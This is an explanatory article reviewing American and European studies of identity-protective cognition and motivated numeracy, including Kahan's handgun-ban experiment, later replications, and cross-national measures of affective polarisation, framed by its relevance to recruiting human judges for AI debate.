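# Does identity-protective cognition hold outside the United States? The cross-national evidence and what it means for judges of AI debates

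## What is identity-protective cognition, and what did the American studies find?

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to judge evidence so that the conclusion fits the beliefs that mark one's group. Someone whose friends all oppose gun control may accept a weak study that supports their side and find fault with a sound one that doesn't, without noticing the double standard. Psychologists count this as a form of motivated reasoning, the wider habit of reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where researchers usually sort people into liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

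How far identity-protective cognition extends beyond the United States matters in practice for AI safety. In AI debate, a proposed method of supervising AI, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers recruit judges online, often from several countries. If judges lean towards what their group believes, the better argument can lose, so researchers need to know which groups matter in each country. The American findings are the place to start, but they are less certain than their fame suggests.

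### Where the idea came from

White men in the United States report less fear of various risks than women and members of minorities do. Researchers call this the white male effect, and it long lacked a good explanation. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed that people credit or dismiss claims of danger selectively, in ways that protect their standing in a group. For example, if owning guns is part of how a group lives, the claim that guns are dangerous also threatens the group. Kahan and his colleagues tested the proposal on 1,800 people and found that the influence of gender and race on perceived risk depended on a person's cultural worldview.

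Cultural worldviews are positions on two scales. One runs from hierarchy, roughly the view that authority should follow rank, to equality, roughly the view that authority should be shared evenly. The other runs from individualism, where people look after themselves, to community, where they look after one another. The men with little fear were mostly white men who scored as both hierarchical and individualistic. Kahan, a law professor at Yale, later wrote on the Cultural Cognition Project's website that there isn't a white male effect, only a "white male hierarch individualist effect".

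The scales let researchers define groups without mentioning a party, which is useful in countries with many parties or weak ones. In the United States, hierarchical individualists tend to be conservative and Republican, and egalitarian communitarians tend to be liberal and Democratic, but people with strong worldviews are often not strong partisans.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that identity-protective cognition makes sense for the individual. Being wrong about climate change does an ordinary person no harm, because her own shopping, voting and talking have too little effect to change the climate or the law. But if she disagrees with the people she lives and works among, she may lose their trust, her reputation and even chances to earn a living, so she has reason to read the evidence in whatever way keeps her in agreement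 with them. Kahan and colleagues call this "expressive rationality" because the belief signals who she is. When everybody does this, everybody is worse off, since a country can then fail to agree on facts that it needs.

The argument applies to few facts. Kahan and colleagues stress that Americans do not divide along political lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off harmful radiation, and that people at every level of scientific understanding generally get these facts right. Political division starts only once a position on a fact has become a badge of group membership. Which facts become badges depends on a country's history, so even if people everywhere had the same tendency, the topics that trigger it could differ between countries.

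### The skin cream and the handgun ban

A popular rival explanation is that people disagree about risk because they understand science poorly and rely on gut reactions. If so, people who are better with numbers should disagree less. Kahan and colleagues designed an experiment in which this explanation and identity-protective cognition predicted different results. The polling firm YouGov ran it with 1,111 American adults in April and May 2013.

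The participants first took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Each then saw one version of a covariance task, a puzzle in which one reads a two-by-two table of counts and decides whether a measure helped or harmed. In the neutral version, researchers had tried a new cream on patients with a skin rash and compared them with untreated patients after two weeks. Yu and Opfer (2024), who later repeated the experiment, reprint the counts in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. The last column below is not part of the puzzle.

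| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 of 298 = 74.8% |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 | 107 of 128 = 83.6% |

The right method is to compare the share of patients who improved in each row, as McGill University does in an explainer of the puzzle. Patients who used the cream improved less often than those who didn't, so the table favours the answer that the cream makes rashes worse. Most people instead take one of two shortcuts. Some compare 223 with 75 in the top row and conclude that the cream works because most of its users got better, which ignores the untreated patients. Others compare 223 with 107 in the left-hand column and reach the same conclusion, which ignores that more than twice as many people used the cream. Kahan and colleagues picked the numbers to make both shortcuts fail, so people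 who use either one do worse than chance. Across all versions, 59% of the answers were wrong.

The experimenters could reverse the correct answer, from favoring the cream to counting against it or the other way around, by swapping the two column headings and leaving every number in place.

Then they changed the story. In the political version the rows stood for cities that had banned private citizens from carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not, and the columns for cities where crime had gone down or up. Again the headings could go either way round. A correct answer was now congenial to some participants, meaning that it suited the position of their own group, and uncongenial to others. Liberal Democrats would rather hear that the ban cut crime, conservative Republicans that it raised crime. (Kahan and colleagues placed people by party and ideology so that others could compare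 results. They add that cultural worldviews gave the same pattern, only stronger.)

On the skin cream problem, numeracy made a large difference and politics made none. Among people in the top tenth for numeracy, 75% got it right. Only 57% of the top tenth got the handgun ban problem right, and who succeeded depended on which conclusion the table supported. When the correct answer fit their politics, conservative Republicans with high numeracy scores were 21 percentage points more likely to find it than those with low scores, and the same gap among liberal Democrats was 32 points. When the correct answer went against their politics, the gaps shrank to 3 and 11 points, and Kahan and colleagues could not distinguish either from zero.

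In their explanation, numerate liberals and conservatives have the same skill but use it only when they dislike the easy answer. When the table's left-hand column is headed "decrease in crime", the shortcut suggests that the ban worked. A liberal Democrat likes this answer, stops there, and is wrong. A conservative Republican dislikes it and looks again, and if she is good with numbers she spots the error.

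### Two claims that travel together

People who cite this experiment often conflate two separate claims that come from it. The first is that people answer correctly more often when the correct answer is congenial than when it is uncongenial. The difference, in percentage points, is the accuracy gap. The second, called ability amplification, is that this gap is wider among people who reason better. Kahan and colleagues estimated the gap by comparing opposed partisans who had seen the same table. It was 25 points (give or take 10) for people who got three numeracy questions right and 45 points (give or take 14) for people who got seven right, so the amplification was 20 points.

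A gap could exist without amplification. If everyone leaned towards the congenial answer by the same amount, regardless of ability, there would still be a gap, and more schooling in statistics would neither widen nor close it.

The experiment became famous for ability amplification because the result was surprising and fitted earlier findings. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) note in *Bayesian or biased* that American opinion surveys tend to find the sharpest political disagreement among the most cognitively sophisticated people on each side. But the 20-point estimate had a margin of 16 points either way, so the data were compatible with anything from about 4 points to about 36, which is weak support for a claim about how intelligence works in politics.

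Other American teams then looked for the same effect. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave 1,202 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, six tables each. The topics included gun control, climate change, welfare and Obamacare, and the numbers ranged from easy to hard. People did better when the correct answer suited their politics, whatever the difficulty. More numerate people did better overall, but their advantage was no larger on tables whose correct answer suited their politics. The study isn't a clean test of the 2017 explanation, though, because Baker and colleagues chose numbers for which the top-row shortcut always led to the right answer. Kahan's account of amplification needs a shortcut that misleads, so that more numerate people have an error to catch.

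Kahan and Peters had argued that failed replications of their experiment tended to use small samples of easily recruited people who don't represent the American public. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand designed the study in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) to address this objection. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel recruited by random sampling from the whole population, and checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. They preregistered their plan, and in January 2022 they gave 2,355 people the numbers from the original experiment under one of five political headings: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

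There was an accuracy gap, with people 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the result agreed with their politics. This is an average over the whole sample, while the 45 and 25 points of 2017 are predictions for people well to the left or right, so the smaller number doesn't mean that the gap had shrunk by that much. There was no ability amplification, as numeracy improved people's answers by almost the same amount whether or not the result was congenial (the estimated difference was 0.002).

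The gun-control group came closest to a direct replication, but its pattern leaned the other way. The gap was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. With fewer than 500 people per topic, that could well be chance, and Stagnaro and colleagues do not claim a reversal. Only the tax question produced a pattern like the original one, and it was not statistically significant. Across all five topics, roughly four times as many people read political tables as in the 2017 experiment, so the missing amplification is hard to attribute to chance.

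American studies have repeatedly found a modest accuracy gap, but the evidence for ability amplification is mixed. Amplification appeared in the original experiment but not in the best American sample tested since. Researchers in Europe have also run versions of the task. If a study in another country finds no amplification, that alone doesn't show that the country differs from the United States.

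### Doubt with no group to protect

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise a further difficulty with the accuracy gap. They object to experiments in which identical methods lead to a congenial result for some participants and an uncongenial one for others. The experimenter means to change only whether the participant would like the result to be true, but switching the result also changes other things that affect reasoning, such as whether the result fits what the participant already thought. Conservatives who see a table in favour of a handgun ban may dislike the result and, separately, find it implausible.

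A prior belief is what a person thought about the specific claim before seeing the evidence. Two people with different priors can treat the same evidence in the same way and still end up far apart. Suppose a supporter of handgun bans thinks it 80% likely that they cut crime, and a sceptic thinks it 20% likely. Both read a study in which crime rose under the bans, and both think that result is three times as likely if bans don't work as if they do. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, each should divide their odds by three. The supporter's odds fall from 4:1 to 4:3, a probability of 57%, and the sceptic's fall from 1:4 to 1:12, about 8%. Both have correctly revised their odds by the same factor, but the supporter still thinks bans probably work.

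Prior beliefs can affect answers even in the covariance task, which asks only what one table shows, if readers don't fully trust their own reading. Suppose the same two people see a table that at first glance favours the ban, and each knows that such first impressions are right 70% of the time. Each also expects studies to support their own view, so before looking, the supporter gives an 80% chance that the table favours the ban and the sceptic gives 20%. After the first glance, the supporter is 90% sure that it does (0.56 against 0.06). The sceptic is only 37% sure (0.14 against 0.24), and so has good reason to work out the percentages. In this task the first impression is wrong, so the sceptic finds the right answer and the supporter doesn't. Although neither person has considered what their friends would think, an experimenter who knows only how they vote will record an accuracy gap, and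 will also record ability amplification if working out the percentages takes some skill with numbers.

Baker and colleagues mention a simpler explanation for the same result, that some people may think they are being asked what they now believe, all things considered.

The 2017 data hint that participants' expectations affected their answers. People of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it supported the conclusion that the ban raised crime than when it supported the opposite. Party loyalty can't explain this difference, because the estimate is for people in the political middle. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted it, and suggest that many participants of all outlooks expected a ban to fail.

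Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by adding a measure of prior belief to their analysis. Agreement with the participant's prior was associated with about 6 points of accuracy, and agreement with the participant's politics with about 8, down from 9.3 before the adjustment. This is decent evidence that identity has an effect of its own. It is not conclusive, because a survey question measures a belief only roughly, so the figure for politics can still include some of the effect of prior belief.

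Yu and Opfer reached a different conclusion in 2021 with 1,000 Mechanical Turk participants. They found no reliable ability amplification when they grouped people by politics. They did find it when they grouped people by their prior attitude to the specific claim, as much for the skin cream as for gun control. Opinions about a skin cream don't affect anyone's standing among friends, so this seems to support the prior-beliefs explanation, but it would be a mistake to rely on it heavily.

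The analysis was unplanned. On the skin-cream question, people answered correctly 37% of the time when the table supported their attitude and 61% of the time when it contradicted it. Neither loyalty nor an honest prior would make people more accurate when the table contradicted them.

A cleaner test assigns identities at random, so that the groups don't differ in their prior beliefs. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski did this in a 2026 experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*. They gave over 600 Americans a sham personality test and used it to put them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The participants then judged whether statements flattering to one country or the other were true, such as that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. People accepted statements that favoured their own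 team more readily than statements that favoured the rival. Differences in knowledge can't explain this because the teams were random, so the cause is probably a wish to side with the group. However, participants didn't risk losing friends or jobs over their answers, so it remains unclear how much of the effect in real politics comes from the social penalties that Kahan's explanation depends on.

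## Why might the effect differ from one country to another?

If even made-up teams like Team Spain and Team Greece can sway people's judgement, the tendency may exist everywhere. But the accuracy gap could still be wide in one country and absent in another, because countries differ in which groups people belong to and what those groups disagree about.

Four features of American politics could plausibly make the effect larger in the United States. Two parties compete and seldom govern together, their supporters dislike each other, party tends to align with religion, region and values, and party leaders take opposite sides on questions of fact. Each feature suggests a different prediction about other countries.

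### Parties and coalitions

A voter in a two-party country who drops her party's view of a disputed fact ends up agreeing with the opposing party. With six or eight parties, she can often find a respectable party close to her own that already shares her doubts. Coalitions may further weaken the link between beliefs and party identity, since it is awkward to treat a belief as a sign of being on the other side when next year's coalition partner holds it. Survey evidence is partly consistent with this. Supporters of parties that have governed together like each other more than their ideologies would predict, even after the coalition ends.

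On this account, the accuracy gap should shrink as the number of parties grows, and it should be smallest between supporters of parties that share power. But a researcher can find a shrinking gap by mistake. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems*, a study of Belgium and the Netherlands, refers to the idea that voters in a system with many parties still see two opposing camps and favour one of them. If they do, sorting people by party instead of by camp could make the gap look smaller than it is.

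Suppose a country has four equal parties, two on the left and two on the right, and people answer correctly 60% of the time when the answer suits their camp and 50% when it doesn't. The true gap is 10 points. A researcher compares supporters of one left-wing party with everybody else. When the table favours the left, the party's supporters score 60% and everybody else averages 53.3%, because a third of them are also on the left. The researcher therefore measures a gap of 6.7 points instead of 10.

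Many Europeans also feel no attachment to any party. Researchers can exclude them, which leaves only the more committed partisans, or assign them to the nearest party, which adds people with little partisan identity to protect. Two teams could therefore report quite different gaps for the same country.

### How much the sides dislike each other

Affective polarisation is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the others. It bears on the accuracy gap because Kahan's explanation depends on people losing standing with their own group when they disagree with it, and they presumably lose more where agreeing with the other side looks like disloyalty. If so, the gap should be widest in the most polarised countries and, within any country, among the people with the strongest feelings about the political sides.

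*American Affective Polarization in Comparative Perspective* (Gidron, Adams and Horne, 2020) cites a poll in which 40% of Democrats and Republicans agreed that people in the other party were "downright evil". To tell whether the United States is the extreme case, we need a measure of such hostility that works in a country with thirteen parties as well as in one with two.

American surveys ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract people's rating of the other party from their rating of their own. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro calculate that the average difference rose from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 points in 2020.

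Surveys elsewhere usually ask people to rate each party from 0 to 10, which leaves open what to subtract from what. Reiljan (2019), in *'Fear and loathing across party lines' (also) in Europe*, introduced an Affective Polarisation Index that averages the distances between a person's own party and each of the others, with more weight on bigger parties. It needs people to have a party of their own. In 2021 the political scientist Markus Wagner proposed a measure without this requirement, and Kasper, Schumacher and Bakker (2025), in *Assessing Affective Polarization*, set it out in two steps:

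mean = Σ v × r

spread = √( Σ v × (r − mean)² )

Here r is a person's rating of a party, v is the party's share of the vote, and the sum runs over all parties. The spread is the standard deviation of the person's ratings, weighted by vote share. Someone who rates every party the same scores 0, whether she likes or dislikes them all. The highest possible score is 5, for someone who gives 10 to parties that together won half the vote and 0 to the rest.

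A person who rates two parties of equal size 9 and 1 has a mean rating of 5. Each rating is 4 away from the mean, so the spread, which is the square root of the average squared distance, is 4.0. Another person rates four parties of equal size 9, 7, 3 and 1. His mean is also 5, but the squared distances are 16, 4, 4 and 16, which average 10, so his spread is about 3.2. He likes his favourite and hates his least favourite as much as the first person does, but his score is lower because he has milder feelings about the other two parties. The lower score is fair if a neighbouring party he quite likes softens the conflict, but misleading if the disputed fact is closely identified with the party he hates.

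Wagner weighted parties by vote share, arguing that disliking a large competitor matters more than disliking a fringe party. With this weighting, some of the growth in a country's score can come from election results alone. Suppose a woman rates three parties 8, 7 and 0. If the hated party has 10% of the vote and the others 45% each, her spread is 2.3. If the hated party grows to 30% and the others fall to 35% each, her spread rises to 3.5, though her feelings haven't changed.

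The choice of parties a survey asks about can also affect its results. Thirteen parties sat in the Dutch parliament when Kasper and colleagues collected their data, but the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, the collection of election surveys behind many international comparisons, asks about nine at most. When Kasper and colleagues calculated scores from only five of the thirteen Dutch parties, the correlation with the full score averaged 0.70 but ranged from 0.36 to 0.95 depending on which five they included. Short lists worked best when the parties were large and ideologically varied.

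### Is the United States the extreme case?

Boxell and colleagues used 149 surveys from twelve wealthy democracies to estimate how fast affective polarisation had changed in each country. The figures below are in points per decade on a scale of 0 to 100. The starting year varies by country, from 1967 to 1993.

| Country | Surveys | Whole period | Since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 | +5.6 | +9.3 |
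| Switzerland | 6 | +5.1 | +0.4 |
| France | 6 | +2.6 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | 12 | +2.1 | +3.4 |
| Canada | 11 | +1.5 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | 10 | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| Japan | 6 | −0.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | 10 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Britain | 9 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Norway | 10 | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | 10 | −3.0 | +3.4 |
| Germany (West) | 42 | −3.7 | −2.4 |

The United States ranks first in both columns, but its lead over Switzerland for the whole period is small and well within the margin of error. When Boxell's team put all the surveys on the same coarse five-point scale, Switzerland moved ahead. The estimates since 2000 are even less certain, because every country except Germany has seven surveys or fewer in that period.

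These are rates of growth, and hostility can grow quickly from a low level. Gidron and colleagues compared the level of hostility in the United States with that in 19 other Western publics and concluded that American polarisation was not extreme, although Americans' dislike of their opponents had risen faster since the mid-1990s than in most of the others. *Patterns of Affective Polarization toward Parties and Leaders across the Democratic World* (Reiljan, Garzia and colleagues, 2023) also cites evidence that some multiparty systems are more polarised than the United States. So the assumption is half right, because the United States probably leads in the growth of hostility but not in its level.

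Newer data haven't overturned this. Garzia, Ferreira Da Silva and Maye (2023), in *Affective Polarization in Comparative and Longitudinal Perspective*, followed eighteen democracies over six decades. They found rising polarisation among partisans in some but not all of them, and confirmed the rise in the American electorate. *Political Polarization in Germany* (2026), from MIDEM, a research centre at Dresden's university of technology, uses a spring 2025 survey of eight EU states, but the sample includes no Americans, so it can't show how the United States compares. Outside the West, *Mapping political polarization around the world*, an analysis by the consultancy WTW, shows India, Mexico and Brazil as more polarised than the United States, in some cases only slightly. Those figures are expert ratings that no opinion polls confirm, so they deserve little weight.

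The United States may still rank near the top in the kind of polarisation relevant to this question. Wagner's comparison suggested that American polarisation is particularly strong among people who identify with a party, and Kahan and colleagues compared committed partisans.

These scores also may not capture the social pressure in Kahan's theory well, because disliking a party is different from disliking the neighbours who vote for it. *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization* (2023) reports that the two were correlated across data from ten countries, but more strongly in some countries than in others. *Fear and Loathing*, a research note on 4,794 people in Denmark, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, asked which emotions people feel towards voters of their own and other parties. Fear was rare, anger was moderate and positive emotions were surprisingly common.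 A high score therefore does not necessarily mean that people would end a friendship over a factual disagreement.

The effect may also depend on whether affective polarisation comes from liking one's own party or disliking the others. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2025) tracks the two separately across 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. Warmth towards one's own party tended to decline in eleven of the twelve countries, and in Greece, Italy, Spain and the United States it is now weaker than dislike of the other parties. Kahan's theory, however, is about people protecting their standing with those whose trust they would hate to lose. If voters loathe the other side but are lukewarm about their own, a country could score high on affective polarisation while its citizens have little standing to protect.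 The theory would then predict a smaller accuracy gap than the score suggests.

Even a clear correlation between polarisation and the accuracy gap would be hard to interpret. People tend to dislike a party more the further its policies are from their own views, so countries with more hostility between parties' supporters are often also countries where people hold very different prior beliefs. As Tappin and colleagues pointed out, different priors can produce a gap on their own.

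### When party, church and region line up

Political scientists use the term "cleavage" for a lasting division in a country's politics, such as class, religion or region. In some countries the cleavages coincide, so a person's party predicts where they live, whether they go to church and what they think about immigration. In other countries the cleavages cross, so a devout farmer may belong to the same union as an atheist and the same party as a banker.

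The accuracy gap should be smaller in countries with crossed cleavages, where people who belong to the same group in one respect often belong to different groups in another. If a woman's friends, colleagues and fellow churchgoers all hold the same view of a disputed fact, she risks all of those relationships by rejecting it. If they are already divided, any belief will put her at odds with some of them, so she has less reason to misread the data. Within a country, the gap should likewise be wider among people whose groups all share the same view. Mehlhaff, in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, adds that it matters how alike the members of each group are, since parties have less in common when the members of each hold similar views. Members of a uniform group also have a clearer belief to defend.

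The evidence for this is indirect. Surveys from many countries find stronger affective polarisation where political divisions align with other divisions, but affective polarisation is not the same as how people interpret a table of data. Boxell and colleagues tested whether polarisation had grown more where party and ideology had become more closely matched. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant, and they had no comparable measure of how closely party matches race or religion.

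Party may therefore be the wrong label for sorting participants in an experiment. A country with crossed cleavages could show almost no gap between parties but a clear one between, for example, religious and secular people, or between Leavers and Remainers in Britain. MIDEM (2024) asked people in ten European countries how they felt about two groups with opposite opinions on an issue, such as immigration, and used the difference between the two ratings as the polarisation score for that issue. Before an experiment, a researcher could use such scores to find the dispute with the most hostility and sort participants by which side they take.

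Cultural worldview scales may not work as well in other countries, because Kahan and his colleagues developed them for American arguments. A question about government interference may separate left from right in Ohio but barely do so in a country whose conservatives are proud of public health care.

How well the worldview scales must work abroad depends on their use. Sorting people within one country requires only that answers there be consistent, so that someone who takes the individualist side on one question tends to take it on the others. Comparing the size of the gap across countries also requires that one step on the scale represent the same difference in outlook in each. Comparing average scores further requires that two people with the same outlook get the same score wherever they live. A scale that doesn't support comparisons between countries can still be useful within each of them.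 The link between feelings about parties and feelings about their voters varies across ten countries, which is a reason to check the worldview scales in each country before relying on them.

Good scores would not guarantee that the groups are real, either. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) looked for clusters of opinion in the World and European Values Surveys and found that people across the world disagreed mainly over cultural issues. In countries that score low on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, culturally conservative clusters made up a majority of citizens. In high-scoring countries, the clusters were more liberal and closer to equal in size. Splitting each sample at its own average always produces two halves, but in a country with a large conservative majority, the "egalitarian" half would include many mild conservatives who don't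 see themselves as a group and so don't risk losing its approval.

### What leaders have said

A factual belief becomes a sign of group membership when someone makes it one, most likely party leaders, but also clergy, union officials or broadcasters. If opposing statements by leaders trigger identity-protective cognition, the accuracy gap should vary at least as much between topics within a country as between countries. It should be close to zero on topics where leaders agree, even in a country with bitter partisan hostility, and should appear only after they split. Climate change and COVID-19 are good test cases because party leaders in different countries handled them differently.

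One comparison points in this direction. Boxell and colleagues compared the trend in affective polarisation with several other trends across twelve countries. It was clearly associated with growing distance between politicians of different parties (p = 0.011), but had a weak or negative association with trends in inequality, trade, online news and the share of people born abroad. With so few countries this is suggestive at best, and Boxell's team note that hostile voters may drive politicians apart as well as the reverse. The measure also covers the general distance between parties. Politicians who are far apart on taxes can still agree about vaccines, so the result only faintly supports a claim about particular facts.

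American leaders may have unusual power to polarise people. Reiljan and colleagues compared feelings about parties with feelings about party leaders in 40 democracies. The two were closely related, and leaders generally polarised people less than parties did. The United States was the only country where leaders polarised people significantly more. Across the sample, leader polarisation was higher relative to party polarisation in presidential systems, in systems with few parties and where government performed poorly. A reasonable guess is that an American president can turn a factual claim into a sign of party loyalty faster than the head of a four-party coalition can, though these data don't test that.

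### The same tendency on different topics

The tendency itself might be the same everywhere despite these differences between countries. If so, studies that choose a locally divisive fact and sort people by the groups it divides should find roughly the same accuracy gap, however many parties a country has and however much their supporters dislike each other. The American benchmark would be the 9.3 points that Stagnaro and colleagues found across the whole population.

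The role of leaders fits this view, because leaders determine which topics produce a gap. The other three explanations conflict with it. If the number of parties, hostility or aligned identities matter in their own right, the size of the gap should differ between two countries even on topics that are equally divisive in both.

Repeating the handgun experiment in translation can't settle the disagreement, because both sides would expect no gap in a country where no party wants citizens to carry concealed handguns. But if believers in a universal tendency can always blame the choice of topic, no missing gap could count against their theory. A fair test would require researchers to commit to their predictions beforehand. They would survey a country to find out how strongly several facts divide it, then predict the largest gap for the most divisive fact. They would also measure prior beliefs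 about each fact, because priors differ most on the most divisive topics.

Researchers would then need two countries where the same fact is about equally divisive but the parties are more hostile to each other in one than in the other. An equal gap in both countries would favour the universal view, and a wider gap in the more hostile country would suggest that hostility matters.

Comparing the size of the effect between countries takes far more people than these experiments usually have. Suppose the gap is 9 points in one country and 4.5 in the other. If each person reads one table and about half of all answers are correct, a researcher needs roughly 7,700 people in each country for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. That is more than three times as many as Stagnaro and colleagues had. Giving each person several tables would reduce the number needed, but with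 only a thousand people in each country, a study could easily miss a real difference or find one that doesn't exist.

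## What happened when the American experiment was repeated in Europe?

European researchers have kept the table from the American experiment but replaced the handgun ban with topics that divide Europeans, such as refugees, border controls, Muslim prayer rooms and gender quotas. The main versions, from Sweden and Britain, all found an accuracy gap. None found clear ability amplification, though most had too few participants to rule it out.

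### Refugees and crime in Sweden

*Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake* (Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 1,015 Swedish adults in December 2016. Participants read a table comparing Norwegian communities that had received refugees with communities that had not, which showed how many in each group had seen crime rise or fall. Lind and colleagues chose Norway so that people would use the figures and not their opinions about Sweden. Some participants saw a version in which refugee intake was associated with more crime, and others saw one in which it was associated with less. All participants also read a table about a skin cream.

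Eight parties sat in the Swedish parliament, and opinions on refugees didn't follow the left–right line closely. Lind and colleagues therefore sorted people with a question about how they saw themselves. "Swedes" think that Swedish citizens should have some privileges and that they owe more help to each other than to foreigners. "World citizens" think that everyone should have equal rights and a claim to help, whatever their nationality. About 38% leaned towards the first description and 40% towards the second, and the main analysis leaves out the people in the middle. The shares who read the table correctly were:

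| Correct answer | Nationally oriented | Globally oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Crime rose where refugees came | 69.3% | 50.5% |
| Crime fell where refugees came | 42.1% | 62.1% |

On average, people were right 65.7% of the time when the answer was congenial and 46.3% of the time when it was uncongenial, a gap of about 19 points, with a margin of roughly 7 points either way. On the skin cream question, the groups differed by about 7 points on each table, in opposite directions, and neither difference was statistically significant.

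The nationally oriented were not necessarily more biased, even though the direction of the result changed their accuracy by 27 points and that of the globally oriented by only 12. Both groups together did 8 points better when crime rose. If that table was easier for everybody, perhaps because most people expected that result, the two groups were equally biased. The four percentages are not enough to tell whether this was the case or one group really was more biased.

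The gap was larger among people who identified more strongly with one side. Groups near the two ends of the scale differed by 31 points on one table and 34 on the other, while people who leaned only slightly either way did not differ significantly. The pattern was similar but weaker when Lind and colleagues sorted people by left and right instead.

The question used to measure identity asks about duties to foreigners, though, and someone who thinks Swedes should come first probably already expected refugees to bring crime. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of identity from that of prior beliefs, a problem it shares with the American studies.

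The same research group returned to the topic in 2019. In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021) gave 1,211 Swedes three tables each. About a sixth of the participants were students from a pilot. The refugee table always showed crime falling, and a new table on gender quotas always showed companies with quotas performing worse. The third table was about skin lotion. The researchers sorted people on quotas by asking whether they cared more about equality in the labour market or about companies' freedom to hire whom they like.

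Nationally oriented people were 14 points less likely than cosmopolitan ones to see from the table that crime had fallen. People who put equality first were 13 points less likely to see that companies with quotas did worse. The groups did equally well on the lotion table, so the gaps are unlikely to come from a difference in skill at reading tables. Without that comparison, skill could have explained them, because each political table pointed in only one direction.

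The 14 points may not be a decline from the 20 points in the equivalent 2016 table, because the sorting differed. In 2019 the scale had no midpoint, so people with mild views had to pick a side and the analysis included them.

### Border controls and prayer rooms in Britain

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) recruited participants for *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The study was open to people registered as British or Dutch, but the "Western European" sample was mostly British. Of the 746 participants, 68% were British, 2% were Dutch and 28% gave no nationality.

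The political table was about a strict new entry policy for immigrants, and its columns showed whether people at risk of radicalisation had become more or less radical. Connor and colleagues sorted participants with Kahan's two worldview scales. They expected egalitarians to do better when the table showed that the policy had backfired, and hierarchical people to do better when it showed that the policy had worked.

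This pattern appeared on both scales and was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.03 for hierarchy against equality, p = 0.04 for individualism against community). On the hierarchy scale, Connor and colleagues report an effect of 0.67 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Since people were right 43% of the time overall, this comes to about 0.67 × 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.16. People one standard deviation above and below the average on the scale therefore differed by roughly 16 percentage points, beyond any difference in their answers about the skin cream. Anything from about 2 to 31 points would fit the data.

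In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues also used Prolific, recruiting 974 non-Muslim residents of the United Kingdom. Participants read about German towns that had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms and judged whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen there. The researchers grouped them by their scores on a questionnaire measuring right-wing authoritarianism, a mixture of respect for authority, conservatism and attachment to tradition. They compared only the 323 participants who scored at least one standard deviation above or below the average.

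On their first attempt, 70.5% of people low in authoritarianism read the table correctly when it showed extremism falling, and 52.3% did when it showed extremism rising. Among people high in authoritarianism, the figures were 30.6% and 53.7%. The gap between the two versions of the table averages about 21 points across the two groups. But each percentage is based on only about 40 people, so its margin of error is around 15 points.

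The skin cream results are another reason for caution. Over two attempts at the same table, people high in authoritarianism were right 67.9% of the time when it showed that the cream helped and 36.0% when it showed that the cream did harm. People low in authoritarianism did somewhat better when it showed harm. If "the cream works" were an authoritarian belief, these results would amount to an accuracy gap of 22 points, larger than the 16 points for prayer rooms over the same two attempts.

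The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Perhaps people who respect authority also trust new medicines more. The two groups read a table differently even when neither has a position to defend, and some of the prayer-room gap could have a similar cause.

### Does numeracy widen the gap?

In both countries, people with better numeracy scores read the tables more accurately, but that alone isn't ability amplification.

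Connor and colleagues found no sign of amplification on either worldview scale (p = 0.72 and p = 0.87). They had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money at 746. This shortfall weakens the null result on amplification more than it weakens the finding of an accuracy gap. The accuracy gap was large enough to detect anyway, but amplification is a difference between two gaps, and estimating it takes much more data.

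The estimate for hierarchy was −0.07 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.21. By the same rough conversion as before, the gap could have been anywhere from 17 points narrower to 24 points wider among people one standard deviation above average in numeracy than among people one standard deviation below. That range includes Kahan's 20 points of amplification.

Using simulated data, Connor and colleagues found that their sample could reliably detect amplification only if it raised pseudo-r², a measure of explained variation, by at least 0.0083. The accuracy gap, which is the bias that amplification was supposed to increase, had raised it by only 0.004 to 0.005. Amplification would therefore have had to explain more of the variation in people's answers than the bias itself. With the planned 1,600 participants, the threshold would have dropped to about 0.004, which is still demanding.

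The numeracy test was also rather easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it did little to separate good reasoners from very good ones. The result shows only that ability amplification wasn't enormous in this sample, not that Europeans are free of it.

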